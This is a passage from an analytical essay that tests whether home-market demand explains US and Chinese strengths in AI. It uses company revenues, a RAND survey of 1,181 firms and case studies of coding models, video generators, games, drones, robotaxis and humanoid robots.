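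MiniMax is far from that point. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $116.6 million, and $20.8 million remained after the cost of providing its services. That covered about 7% of the $296.9 million it spent on research and development. These figures come from 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), which points out that a developer can make money on every request to a model while losing far more on the next model.

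Revenue can also change what a company researches. 降噪NoNoise attributes OpenAI's decision to close its video generator, Sora, partly to the success of Claude, whose coding ability was raising Anthropic's revenue while Sora was expensive to run. OpenAI moved resources to coding and business services. This is a journalist's reading of OpenAI's motives, but if it is right, American firms' demand for coding tools helped China's position in video by drawing OpenAI away from it. Google continued to develop both coding and video successfully, so a company with enough money can pursue both.

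### Whether the lead or the revenue came first

American developers led in language models, the basis of coding agents, before those models brought in much revenue. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories then rushed to develop their own models, and many started with Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

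The large sums came later still. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough to buy around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900 in the prospectus. So most of these customers arrived after that model was released, and investors had covered much of the cost of developing it.

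Anthropic's sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks the likely cause was a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', although he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull. If he is right, business customers switch quickly, and a large home market gives a developer little protection once a competitor has a better model.

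Expected demand could still have come first, as it did with medicines. American firms' spending on software gave investors good reason to think coding tools would sell. But according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. That is more than a hundred times the American software market. An investor who believes even part of that figure is betting on demand from office work in general, in every country where Anthropic can sell.

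Microsoft has many office software customers, but the best coding model came from Anthropic, which started in 2021 and reaches many of its customers through Microsoft and two other competitors. Qi Ruifeng, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told 降噪NoNoise that American advances tend to start with a better model, which then leads to new products, while in China existing businesses such as short drama can push developers to improve the model. If he is right, domestic demand explains Chinese progress in video models better than American progress in coding models.

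Most plausibly, investors and researchers created the American lead before business customers began paying to maintain it in 2026. If so, American demand did not create the lead but may help explain why it lasts.

### Fast progress with a weak home market

Chinese coding models improved quickly in 2026 even though China lacks a large market for business software, which suggests that such a market isn't necessary for making good ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 24 and debuted in fourth place on an Artificial Analysis index that combines many tests, ahead of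 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zhipu's GLM-5 models also made large gains in coding and complex tasks in 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max reached Arena's top ten for front-end coding.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the AI industry. It rates the two sides equal in models but calls the G7 group dominant in digital applications and services. If strong software companies reliably led to strong models, we would expect the G7 group to lead in both.

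Chinese AI companies' revenue grew when their models improved or afterward. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 825 million yuan (about $120 million) from developers and firms that use its models through its online platform. MiniMax earned $73.9 million from similar services, 63% of its revenue. Zhipu's annualized revenue from such services rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, so it earned more in August alone than in the first half of the year. Its sales at the start of 2026 were too small to have paid for much of the research behind the GLM-5 models.

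Investors didn't put in much money at first either. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. They raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, including stock market share sales, but much of that came too late for the models they released in the spring. Their early progress must have been cheap, and the bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones (TechNode, 2026).

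Domestic customers helped finance China's coding models, though not by buying coding tools. Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its other businesses, and Rhodium notes that the large Chinese internet companies' cash still depends on household consumption. Ordinary shoppers may therefore help fund a coding model. Zhipu's clients included government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. In 2025, 73.7% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own computers, at a gross margin of nearly 49%. One project, with a city-owned company in Hangzhou, produced models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. Such work could keep a developer in business but gives it little reason to specialize in programming.

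### Learning from American models

Chinese developers could also catch up without customers by training on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. The developer gives a strong model, the teacher, a set of tasks and records every step of its work. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those steps by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

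where *x* is the task, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the student, with parameters *θ*, gives to that token after seeing the earlier ones. The loss falls as the student makes the teacher's steps more likely.

Coding suits distillation because a computer can run the teacher model's code and discard the attempts that fail. The same is true of the loop from revenue to research. Distillation is also cheap. Arena recorded a median cost of $33.11 per job for Claude Fable 5.2, so records of 100,000 long programming jobs would cost about $3.3 million, or 1% of what MiniMax spent on research in half a year. The teacher's developer also had to pay for research experiments that failed.

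Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have worked together to stop distillation by other companies, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not reply to its reporters' requests for comment. It is hard to say how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model because developers keep their training data secret. Learning from a leader's outputs would explain UBS's low estimate of training costs, but so could efficient engineering.

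Imitation better explains catching up than overtaking. In July, Kimi K3 briefly ranked first in Arena's front-end table, which would be unlikely for a model trained only to copy a weaker one. Moonshot may have combined outputs from several models, or trained K3 further with its own tests. Either way, distillation weakens the link between a country's customers and its models. American firms' payments help finance Claude, and a Chinese developer can then use Claude's outputs to train a competing model. Price competition may also reduce the money that reaches American research. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% at the end of July.

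### Buyers abroad and new buyers at home

Chinese coding models may have demanding business customers in other countries. MiniMax earns more than 60% of its revenue abroad, and in August a Chinese investor saw a billboard for Kimi south of San Francisco's airport, among advertisements for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Demand could therefore still explain how these models developed, but it would be foreign demand. If foreign sales can develop an industry this well, a country doesn't need unusual demand at home.

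Foreign use also brings Chinese developers less money than it might, because anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. On August 26 Zhipu published the parameters of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on the marketplace OpenRouter. A day later, 12 other companies were selling it there, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to Epoch AI's study. To try to avoid losing revenue this way, Moonshot uses a license that requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and it is seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3.

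Open-weight models may improve through use even when they earn little. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March, other people had made more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Alibaba can study and copy whatever they publish. But when a programmer in Texas uses Zhipu's GLM through an American host, the host has the record of what went wrong, and Zhipu doesn't. The cycle therefore gives Chinese developers less information, and much less money, than Anthropic gets from its own customers.

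The Chinese market is also growing, and Zhipu has changed its business to suit it. By the first half of 2026, custom installations had fallen to 13.5% of its revenue because they cost too much to deliver and maintain, and it was moving to standard services that many customers can share. These are easier to sell in large numbers but so far much less profitable. Zhipu's gross margin on model access was 24.6% in that half-year, about half its earlier margin on custom installations, so it needs about twice the sales to have the same amount left for research.

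## Games, drones, cars and robots

Games, drones, cars and robots are fairer tests of the demand explanation than video generators and coding agents, because the explanation came from those two cases.

### Games

Players in China and the United States each spend very roughly $50 billion a year on games. In Krugman's model, specialization depends on relative demand, and China's software market is much smaller than the American one. Chinese players spend about 85 cents on games for every dollar of software sales in their country, while Americans spend about 21 cents. On that comparison, China should specialize in AI for games as well as AI for video, although the similar size of the two games markets would, by itself, give neither country a clear lead in AI for games.

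The most routine job for such AI is making 3D objects. A large game needs thousands of chairs, swords and trees, each a mesh of small polygons with a painted surface. Tencent released an open-weight model for this, Hunyuan3D 2.0, in January 2025. One network generates the bare shape from a picture, and another paints it. Two months later the American games platform Roblox released Cube 3D, which turns shapes into tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model does with words. Microsoft's TRELLIS had come out slightly earlier. Its developers included students at two Chinese universities, so it is hard to assign to one country.

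Interactive worlds are more difficult. They need a world model, which predicts how a scene changes, including in response to actions. Such a model estimates

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

where *x*ₜ is the picture on the screen at step *t* and *a*ₜ is what the player does at that step. An ordinary video generator can refine a whole clip for minutes before anyone sees it. A world model running at 24 pictures a second has about 42 milliseconds for each one, and it can't plan ahead because it doesn't know which button the player will press. It also has to remember what was behind a door the player closed a minute ago.

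Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 in August 2025. It generated worlds from a written description that people could walk around in for a few minutes, at 24 frames per second. The same month, Tencent released GameCraft, trained on more than a million recordings from over 100 big-budget games, and the Chinese company Skywork released an open-weight world model that ran at 25 frames per second. Tencent had its own real-time model by December. Google opened a version of Genie to paying American subscribers in January 2026, with a limit of 60 seconds per world. Google led in the length and variety of its worlds, but only by months.

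Gamers' money explains little of Google's position. Google closed its game-streaming service, Stadia, in January 2023, and London-based DeepMind presented Genie 3 largely as a place to train agents. Microsoft has many more gamers as customers, and their play contributed directly to its world model, Muse, which it trained on about seven years' worth of play from one of its own online games. In early 2025, Muse produced images of only 300 by 180 pixels. Developers can also learn from games they neither made nor sold. Tencent's recordings included games such as *Red Dead Redemption* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, which American and Polish companies publish.

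Companies in both countries have put talking AI characters in games. The Chinese company NetEase added characters that run on language models to a mobile game in 2023, and in 2025 it added computer-controlled teammates that use technology from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The same year, the American company Epic Games let *Fortnite* players talk to Darth Vader, whose answers came from Google's Gemini. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic fixed the problem within hours.

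None of this shows the Chinese specialization that relative demand predicts. The close race could result from the two home markets being equal in size, but it could also result from companies publishing their methods and rivals copying them.

### Gamers and graphics chips

Gamers had a much larger effect on AI through the chips they bought. To draw a game, a computer has to do the same arithmetic for millions of pixels many times a second, so chipmakers designed graphics processors that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel. Nvidia released software in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, on two Nvidia cards made for gamers.

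Gaming sales continued to fund most of this hardware for years. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia had sales of about $2.8 billion from gaming and $340 million from data centers. It spent $1.3 billion on research and development, about four times its data center sales. Without gamers, Nvidia could not have afforded to develop those chips on that scale. It had also made graphics chips for years before anyone knew they would be useful for AI.

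Nvidia's accounts don't show whether those gamers were mainly American, because the company sold most of its chips to Asian manufacturers that built them into cards and computers for the whole world. Chinese gamers were probably more important as chip buyers than their total spending suggests. China banned the sale of game consoles from 2000 until 2014, so people played on computers, often in internet cafés whose machines had graphics cards. In 2012 Chinese players spent about 60 billion yuan (just under $10 billion) on games, mostly computer games. Americans spent more, but much of it went on consoles, several of which used chips from Nvidia's competitors.

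American demand probably mattered most when Nvidia was starting out. The company was founded in California in 1993, when computer gaming was growing quickly in the United States, and it could get to know game developers and players near its offices. Linder described this kind of start. By the time Nvidia's chips became important for AI, gamers around the world, including in China, were financing the company.

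### Drones

DJI, which Frank Wang founded in Shenzhen in 2006, came to dominate the world market for consumer drones, with a share of around 70% by most estimates. If domestic demand determined who leads in drones, the United States would have had a good chance, because Americans were enthusiastic early buyers. American universities and companies were also strong in computer vision.

DJI's first products were flight controllers for hobbyists, the small computers that keep a model helicopter stable. A helicopter or a drone with four rotors tips over unless something corrects it many times a second. A standard controller measures the error *e*, the difference between the tilt the pilot wants and the actual tilt, and changes the motors' thrust by

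$$u=K_p\,e+K_i\int e\,dt+K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term corrects the current tilt. The second builds up when a steady wind keeps pushing the drone the same way. The third slows the correction as the drone approaches the right angle, so it doesn't swing past. Engineers choose the three constants *K* by calculation and many test flights.

The Phantom, which DJI released in 2013, put such a controller into a drone that a beginner could fly out of the box. Beginners crash, lose sight of the drone and want to film themselves while skiing, so better software was valuable to household buyers. The Phantom 4 of 2016 used cameras to stop in front of obstacles and follow a moving person. Its vision chip came from Movidius, a California company. Consumer demand therefore gave DJI a strong reason to develop vision software, but most of that demand came from abroad. Press reports from the mid-2010s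 put the foreign share of DJI's sales at about 80%.

DJI fits Linder's exception for cases where foreign demand is easy to see. Anyone could learn what American hobbyists wanted by watching their videos online. DJI also had a supply advantage because Shenzhen's phone industry made cheap cameras, batteries, motors and sensors, often near DJI's engineers. Chinese farms became large buyers of crop-spraying drones only after DJI had become the leader.

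DJI's American competitors had domestic demand and, in one case, excellent AI. 3D Robotics in California stopped making consumer drones in 2016, a year after it released its main product, and the camera maker GoPro left the market in 2018. Skydio, also from California, released a drone with 13 cameras in 2018, and reviewers found it better than DJI's at following a person through trees without hitting anything. Skydio gave up its consumer business in 2023 to concentrate on companies, police and the military. DJI had the most customers throughout, but for several years Skydio probably made the consumer drone that was best at flying itself.

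### Cars

People in China bought about 14 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids in 2025, compared with roughly 1.5 million in the United States. Carmakers compete fiercely for Chinese buyers, partly by offering driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In February 2025 BYD, China's largest electric-car maker, announced that it would fit its assistance system to nearly all its models, including a small hatchback that cost about 70,000 yuan ($10,000), at no extra charge.

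The American carmaker Tesla began offering city driving assistance in China that month for 64,000 yuan, almost the price of the BYD hatchback. Chinese households may want driver assistance very much, but competition has led carmakers to include it in the price of the car. Tesla's assistance system had about 1.1 million paying users worldwide at the end of 2025. BYD alone sold more than twice that many cars with assistance systems during the year, though the cheapest versions are useful mainly on highways. The prediction holds fairly well for the number of cars with such systems, but it is less clear whether the best Chinese systems are better than Tesla's.

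A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so it must fail far less often than a driver-assistance system. Suppose an assistance system needs help once every 1,000 kilometers. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometers a year has to take over about 15 times and may be satisfied with that. A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, each driving 300 kilometers a day, would need help 750 times a day. Selling millions of cars with driver assistance provides data on unusual situations, but it does not by itself produce a system that can drive without a human.

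American companies narrowly led in robotaxis. Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 2,500 robotaxis in late 2025 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go gave more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had about 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the car, and removed the employee from some of its cars in January 2026.

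Wages could explain part of this pattern. If a driver costs $20 an hour in one country and $5 in the other, a robotaxi that works 12 hours a day saves about $88,000 a year in the first and $22,000 in the second. Companies in the first country can afford expensive sensors, while those in the second have to build a cheap car. Baidu's latest robotaxi costs only about $28,000 to make, far less than Waymo's. American coding agents are similarly more expensive than Chinese ones.

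However, the dates do not support a demand explanation for the American lead. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and hired several engineers who had competed in driverless-car races run by the American military's research agency. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Until then, Google funded the work from search advertising, joined toward the end by outside investors. These funders expected a market, but passengers had not yet paid enough to finance the research.

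### Who buys robots in China

Factories are the largest established buyers of robots. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to Semafor's *Countries grapple with China’s robotics lead*. China has been the largest market since 2013, but it became a net exporter of industrial robots only in 2025, as Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports. In the first half of 2026, these exports grew by 18.6% from a year earlier, to 6.29 billion yuan. The home-market effect predicts this order, with a large home market first and exports later. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* similarly describes a decade-long push to spread robots through the economy, with robot makers now looking for new markets. But subsidies encouraged Chinese factories to automate, so some of the demand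 came from policy.

Humanoid robots have arms and usually legs. Chinese firms made about 90% of those shipped worldwide in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). The Hangzhou company Unitree sold 5,500 that year, and AgiBot sold 5,168. Unitree sold 5,632 from 2023 to 2025, so it sold no more than about 130 in the first two years combined.

Few of these robots went to factories. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, reports from the company's answers to the stock exchange that research and education provided 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Commercial uses such as displays and demonstrations provided another 17.4%, leaving 9% for everything else. Humanoid revenue for those months totaled 595 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million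 IPO in Shanghai*, so universities, schools and laboratories spent about 438 million yuan and all other buyers about 157 million.

Households account for very little of the demand for humanoid robots. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (September 2026) still described homes as a future market, in an article about a robot 88 centimeters tall that fits in a backpack. Many people rent a humanoid for a day. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), a report on the rental market, describes a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought one for $30,000 and rents it out at 3,000 yuan ($443) a day for exhibitions, performances and marriage proposals. At that rate he needs 68 days of rentals to earn back the purchase price, not counting repairs and transport. He calls today's humanoids "oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

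The state is a more serious customer. Chinese government purchases of humanoids and related systems rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, according to a Reuters review cited in the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*. That would buy about 2,500 of Unitree's G1 humanoids at their starting price of 85,000 yuan, although much of the money must have gone to other equipment and more expensive robots. The increase came a year before Unitree's sales took off. China Money Network's *China’s Push for Humanoid Robots Faces Demand Challenges* (2026) reports that state-owned companies have also been major buyers, especially for power plants and data centers.

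Some state-owned companies already use four-legged robots for practical work. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* lists electricity grid companies, oil companies and a steelmaker that use Unitree's robots to inspect chemical parks, substations and coal mines. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, and Hernández Dalas thinks this business built much of the manufacturing base for its humanoids. Humanoids brought in 1.9% of Unitree's revenue in 2023, or about 3 million yuan. Unitree therefore had a working business and some experience making robot legs before there was much demand for humanoids. This fits the tendency of countries to develop new specialties close to their existing ones.

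Production has since grown faster than practical uses. *China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) reports that China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025 and that the government publicly warned of a bubble. Matrix Robotics, whose humanoid costs about $99,000, had roughly 1,000 orders from customers such as hotels and coffee chains, but said it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026. These companies are looking hard for buyers, so domestic demand probably isn't what drew them into the business.

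Shipments are also a poor measure of the robots' AI. Balancing and moving is a different problem from deciding what to do in a messy room. Developers often train a robot to walk in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies fall over and try again on surfaces with different friction. A dance routine requires this skill but few decisions, while sorting parcels requires the robot to recognize an object it hasn't seen before, pick it up and recover if it slips. Chan writes that by some measures the United States is ahead in the AI for robots' "brains," while China leads in mass production, hardware and the collection of training data. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese companies are focusing on AI that would let robots think and learn.

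China's humanoids are best at what their current buyers need. Event organizers want a robot that can dance without falling, and laboratories want a cheap, sturdy body that they can write their own software for. Neither group is paying Unitree for a robot that can clean a kitchen. So demand may have influenced what the robots do well, even though it didn't start the industry. Some of that demand came from abroad, where customers provided 43.65% of the revenue from Unitree's main business in 2025.

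### The survey of 1,181 firms

*AI Development in the United States and China*, which the American research organization RAND published in August 2026, shows how common these fields are among each country's AI companies. Zhou (2026) reprints the opening chapter in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. In that chapter, the researchers complain that most claims about the two industries rest on a few famous companies and on government plans.

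The researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and model rankings. They kept only businesses that train or develop AI themselves, 743 of them American and 438 Chinese. AI search agents then classified each company by its products, customers and technology. According to 文化纵横, a Chinese magazine that published an abridged translation, the researchers checked 25 randomly chosen companies by hand and dropped the categories on which people and AI often disagreed. Agreement on the rest was above 90%.

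The percentages below are from RAND, and the numbers of firms are calculated from them. The last column shows China's revealed comparative advantage, treating the two countries as the whole world.

| What the firm works on | Chinese firms | American firms | China's RCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 12% (about 53) | 2% (about 15) | 2.1 |
| Autonomous driving | 14% (61) | 7% (52) | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing | 30% (131) | 15% (111) | 1.5 |
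| Ground robots, including four-legged ones | 24% (105) | 16% (119) | 1.3 |
| Health care and life sciences | 17% (74) | 28% (208) | 0.7 |
| Software only | 26% (114) | 61% (453) | 0.5 |

China is specialized in every field in the table that involves machines, most of all in humanoids. But the United States has more ground robot companies than China, and nearly as many autonomous driving companies. The survey counts a start-up with ten employees the same as Waymo, so its counts don't measure which country's cars or robots are better.

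Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) attributes the pattern to demand. In the United States an hour of a doctor's or security analyst's time is expensive, so companies apply AI to that work, while in China the greatest need is in production lines, vehicle fleets and power grids. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it groups companies by their customers, so a company that sells AI to factories appears under manufacturing. The figures therefore show more about what each country's customers buy than about whether those purchases improved the technology.

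The survey is more informative about how demand reaches developers. In China 56.6% of the companies belong to a larger group with several businesses, compared with 28.8% in the United States, and 16% develop AI mainly for use inside their own group, compared with 10%. Huxiu's examples are the AI teams at the State Grid, telephone companies and carmakers. An engineer at such a company can ask the people on the production line what went wrong, which is close to the exchange between maker and user that Linder thought was difficult across a border. Software sales figures don't include this in-house work.

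Huxiu also stresses that the two countries use almost the same kinds of models. Transformers, the network design behind most language models, appear at 28% of American companies and 27% of Chinese ones. Diffusion models, which include most video generators, appear at 7% in both, so China's strength in video doesn't show up as a larger share of companies using diffusion. But the researchers could not determine the design for 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones. If the percentages are shares of all companies, transformers appear at about 64% of the American companies whose design is known and 84% of the Chinese ones, a much wider gap. RAND treats the Chinese counts as minimums because most of the evidence was in English and Chinese companies disclose less.

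In each country, 19% of the companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. RAND found that the American companies mostly used it to make language models give answers people prefer, while the Chinese companies mostly used it to steer cars, adjust production lines and teach robots to walk.

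## Customers at home and customers abroad

If domestic customers determine what a country specializes in, we would expect developers to sell at home first and export later. Several Chinese AI developers now earn most of their revenue abroad. If they built their products for foreign customers from the start, then foreign demand, not domestic demand, shaped what they specialized in.

### Revenue by place of sale

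MiniMax's figures are the most reliable, because the company reports them to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that 60.8% of revenue came from outside mainland China, down from 71.8% a year earlier. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) puts the share for all of 2025 at about 73%, which implies about 74% for the second half.

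The figures for Kling come from journalists. 降噪NoNoise reported in October 2026 that about 70% of Kling's revenue came from abroad, but named no source. In August, 每日经济新闻 obtained data in which eight of Kling's ten "cash cows" were overseas. For comparison, the table includes Microsoft, using figures from its annual report.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Share from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | first half of 2025 | $30.4 million | 71.8% |
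| MiniMax | second half of 2025 | $48.6 million | about 74% |
| MiniMax | first half of 2026 | $116.6 million | 60.8% |
| Kling | autumn 2026 | about $500 million a year | about 70% |
| Microsoft | year to June 2025 | $282 billion | about 49% |

MiniMax's foreign share of revenue fell because its sales grew faster in China than abroad. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue roughly doubled abroad and rose about 3.6 times in mainland China. Much of the growth in China came from firms and developers. Chinese revenue was $37.2 million higher than a year earlier, while worldwide revenue from MiniMax's consumer apps, which include the video generator Hailuo, rose by only $21.4 million. Unless the apps lost sales abroad, at least $15.8 million of the Chinese growth came from services for firms and developers.

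Other Chinese AI companies also depend on foreign customers. In August 2025, 19 of the 23 top-earning Chinese AI apps made most of their money overseas, according to a study by Unique Research and Tech Buzz China reported in The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money*. The researchers estimated revenue partly from the number of visitors each app's website sent to payment companies such as Stripe. People in China mostly pay through Alipay or WeChat, so this method may miss some domestic sales. The highest-earning Chinese app in the study's world ranking identifies plants, so the dependence on foreign customers isn't limited to video apps.

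A foreign share of 60 or 70% is lower than a Chinese company would have if it sold everywhere in proportion to economic output. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so such a company would make about 83% of its sales abroad. For an American company the figure would be about 75%, because the United States produces about a quarter. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each make about half their revenue outside the United States. MiniMax, Kling and Microsoft all sell roughly twice as much at home as they would if their sales were proportional to output. Comparable revenue figures for the American AI developers are harder to find. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, but many of those users pay nothing.

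Kling made about 30% of its sales in China, which is more surprising given that China had about 80% of the world's short-drama revenue in 2025.

### American users of Chinese models

Some foreign customers of Chinese models are American companies. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported that American companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from February 8, 2026 until the summer, with a peak of 46% in one week. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

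Ramp, an American provider of business payment cards and expense software, found much less use among its customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used a model-serving platform, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Fortune put the July figure at 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January.

Both sets of figures can be right because they count different things. OpenRouter's figures count tokens, and its customers have all chosen a marketplace where switching to a Chinese model is easy. Ramp counts firms, so a plumber with one ChatGPT subscription counts as much as a software company that runs agents all night. The few firms on model-serving platforms also spend much more on AI, with a median of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for all AI-buying businesses. If every firm had the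 same number of employees and spent its group's median, the 5.8% on these platforms would account for more than half of all the AI spending that Ramp sees. Real firms vary too much for that to be a good estimate, but it shows how a small group could use a large share of the tokens.

Platform use only roughly measures use of Chinese models. Ramp's 5.8% includes firms that use a platform for American models, and it misses Chinese models that American firms use in other ways. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for document review that Claude used to do, and the legal AI company Harvey trained a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Law firms that pay for Harvey may not know they are using a model built on a Chinese one.

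Token shares also overstate what Chinese developers earn. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than the best American ones. If American companies send 40% of their tokens to Chinese models at a quarter of the American price, spending on Chinese models is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for every 0.6 spent on American ones, or about 14% of the total. The companies that host open-weight models keep much of that. Most of these customers also still buy from American developers, as Ramp found that 96.4% of the firms on model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

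The attraction seems to be price. The AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek to save money. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai abroad), came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of agents, at about a fifth of the price. At Vercel, which hosts websites and AI tools, daily token use of GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week while the number of customers grew about 80-fold, so the new customers used it only lightly. Americans can also be reluctant to pay for the best American model. Anthropic's Fable 5 made up just 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic in July.

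American buyers are giving Chinese developers a reason to make coding models cheap. Low office pay in China does too, which makes it hard to tell whether American or Chinese demand is responsible for the low prices.

### Two routes to foreign sales

A company with mostly foreign customers may still owe its success to its home market. Chinese viewers and advertisers could have paid for the early work and shown the developers what a video generator had to do. The developers would then have exported the result, as in Krugman's model. In *Kling valued at $18 billion*, Lee describes such an arrangement at Chinese internet companies, whose older businesses supply their AI subsidiaries with cash, data and uses.

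Chinese customers may instead have paid so little that developers went abroad for better prices, and foreign buyers determined what the product became. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, says Chinese start-ups find it harder than American ones to raise money and so favor quick sources of income, such as public-sector projects. She also says many Chinese investors no longer consider AI software start-ups. According to the study she worked on, overseas expansion is the default strategy. The video company HeyGen and the agent developer Manus left China altogether.

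The order in which a company gained home and foreign customers can help show which group built its business. A foreign share of sales that starts low and rises suggests that the company grew at home before exporting, while one that starts high and falls suggests that foreign customers built the business and the home market joined later. It also matters who funded the company before it had many customers. The drone maker DJI shows why the order matters, since it sold mostly abroad while it was still becoming the leader.

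### Kling

Kuaishou released Kling in China in June 2024 and opened an international version that July, so Chinese users had a head start of only weeks. The first paid plans cost 66, 266 and 666 yuan a month, according to Sacra's *Kling subscriptions scaled before enterprise*.

Consumer subscriptions brought in nearly 70% of Kling's revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Lim's *Kuaishou turns a corner in Q1*, so drama studios were not the main early customers. The subscribers included independent creators and professionals, and could have lived anywhere. Kling's annualized revenue passed $100 million in March 2025 and reached $240 million in December, according to *可灵AI年化收入运行率在2025年12月达2.4亿美元* (2026), a press release from Kuaishou (快手). By March 2026 it was about $500 million. That spring, a baseball-themed visual effect spread on social media and took Kling to the top of Apple's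 App Store in 42 countries, including Germany and Brazil, according to Dolphin Research's *Kuaishou (Trans): Bullish on Kling outlook* (2026).

If home demand was driving Kling's sales, the Chinese drama boom should have raised them further. There were about 47,000 new AI comic dramas (animated serials often based on comics) in March 2026 alone, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, according to Dolphin Research's summary of Kuaishou's call with analysts. But Kling's second-quarter revenue, a little over 850 million yuan, also works out at about $500 million a year, so Kling had stopped growing by about March, in the middle of the boom.

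Most of those studios bought ByteDance's Seedance instead, which suggests that Kling's foreign share may also be high because a stronger competitor took the Chinese customers. Low prices at home don't explain it well, at least for 2026, since Chinese studios were paying a premium for Seedance. Kling's foreign share in 2024 and early 2025, before Seedance became a serious rival, would be better evidence than the 70% for 2026.

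The case for a home base is stronger for funding. Kling lost 500 million yuan in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025, Lee reports, and outside investors did not agree to put money in until July 2026. Until then Kuaishou covered the losses, mainly with money from advertising, live streaming and shopping in China. So Chinese households and merchants paid for much of Kling's development, although most of them never bought a generated clip. As at ByteDance, the money could have gone to any kind of AI, so it explains Kling's survival better than it explains Kuaishou's choice of video.

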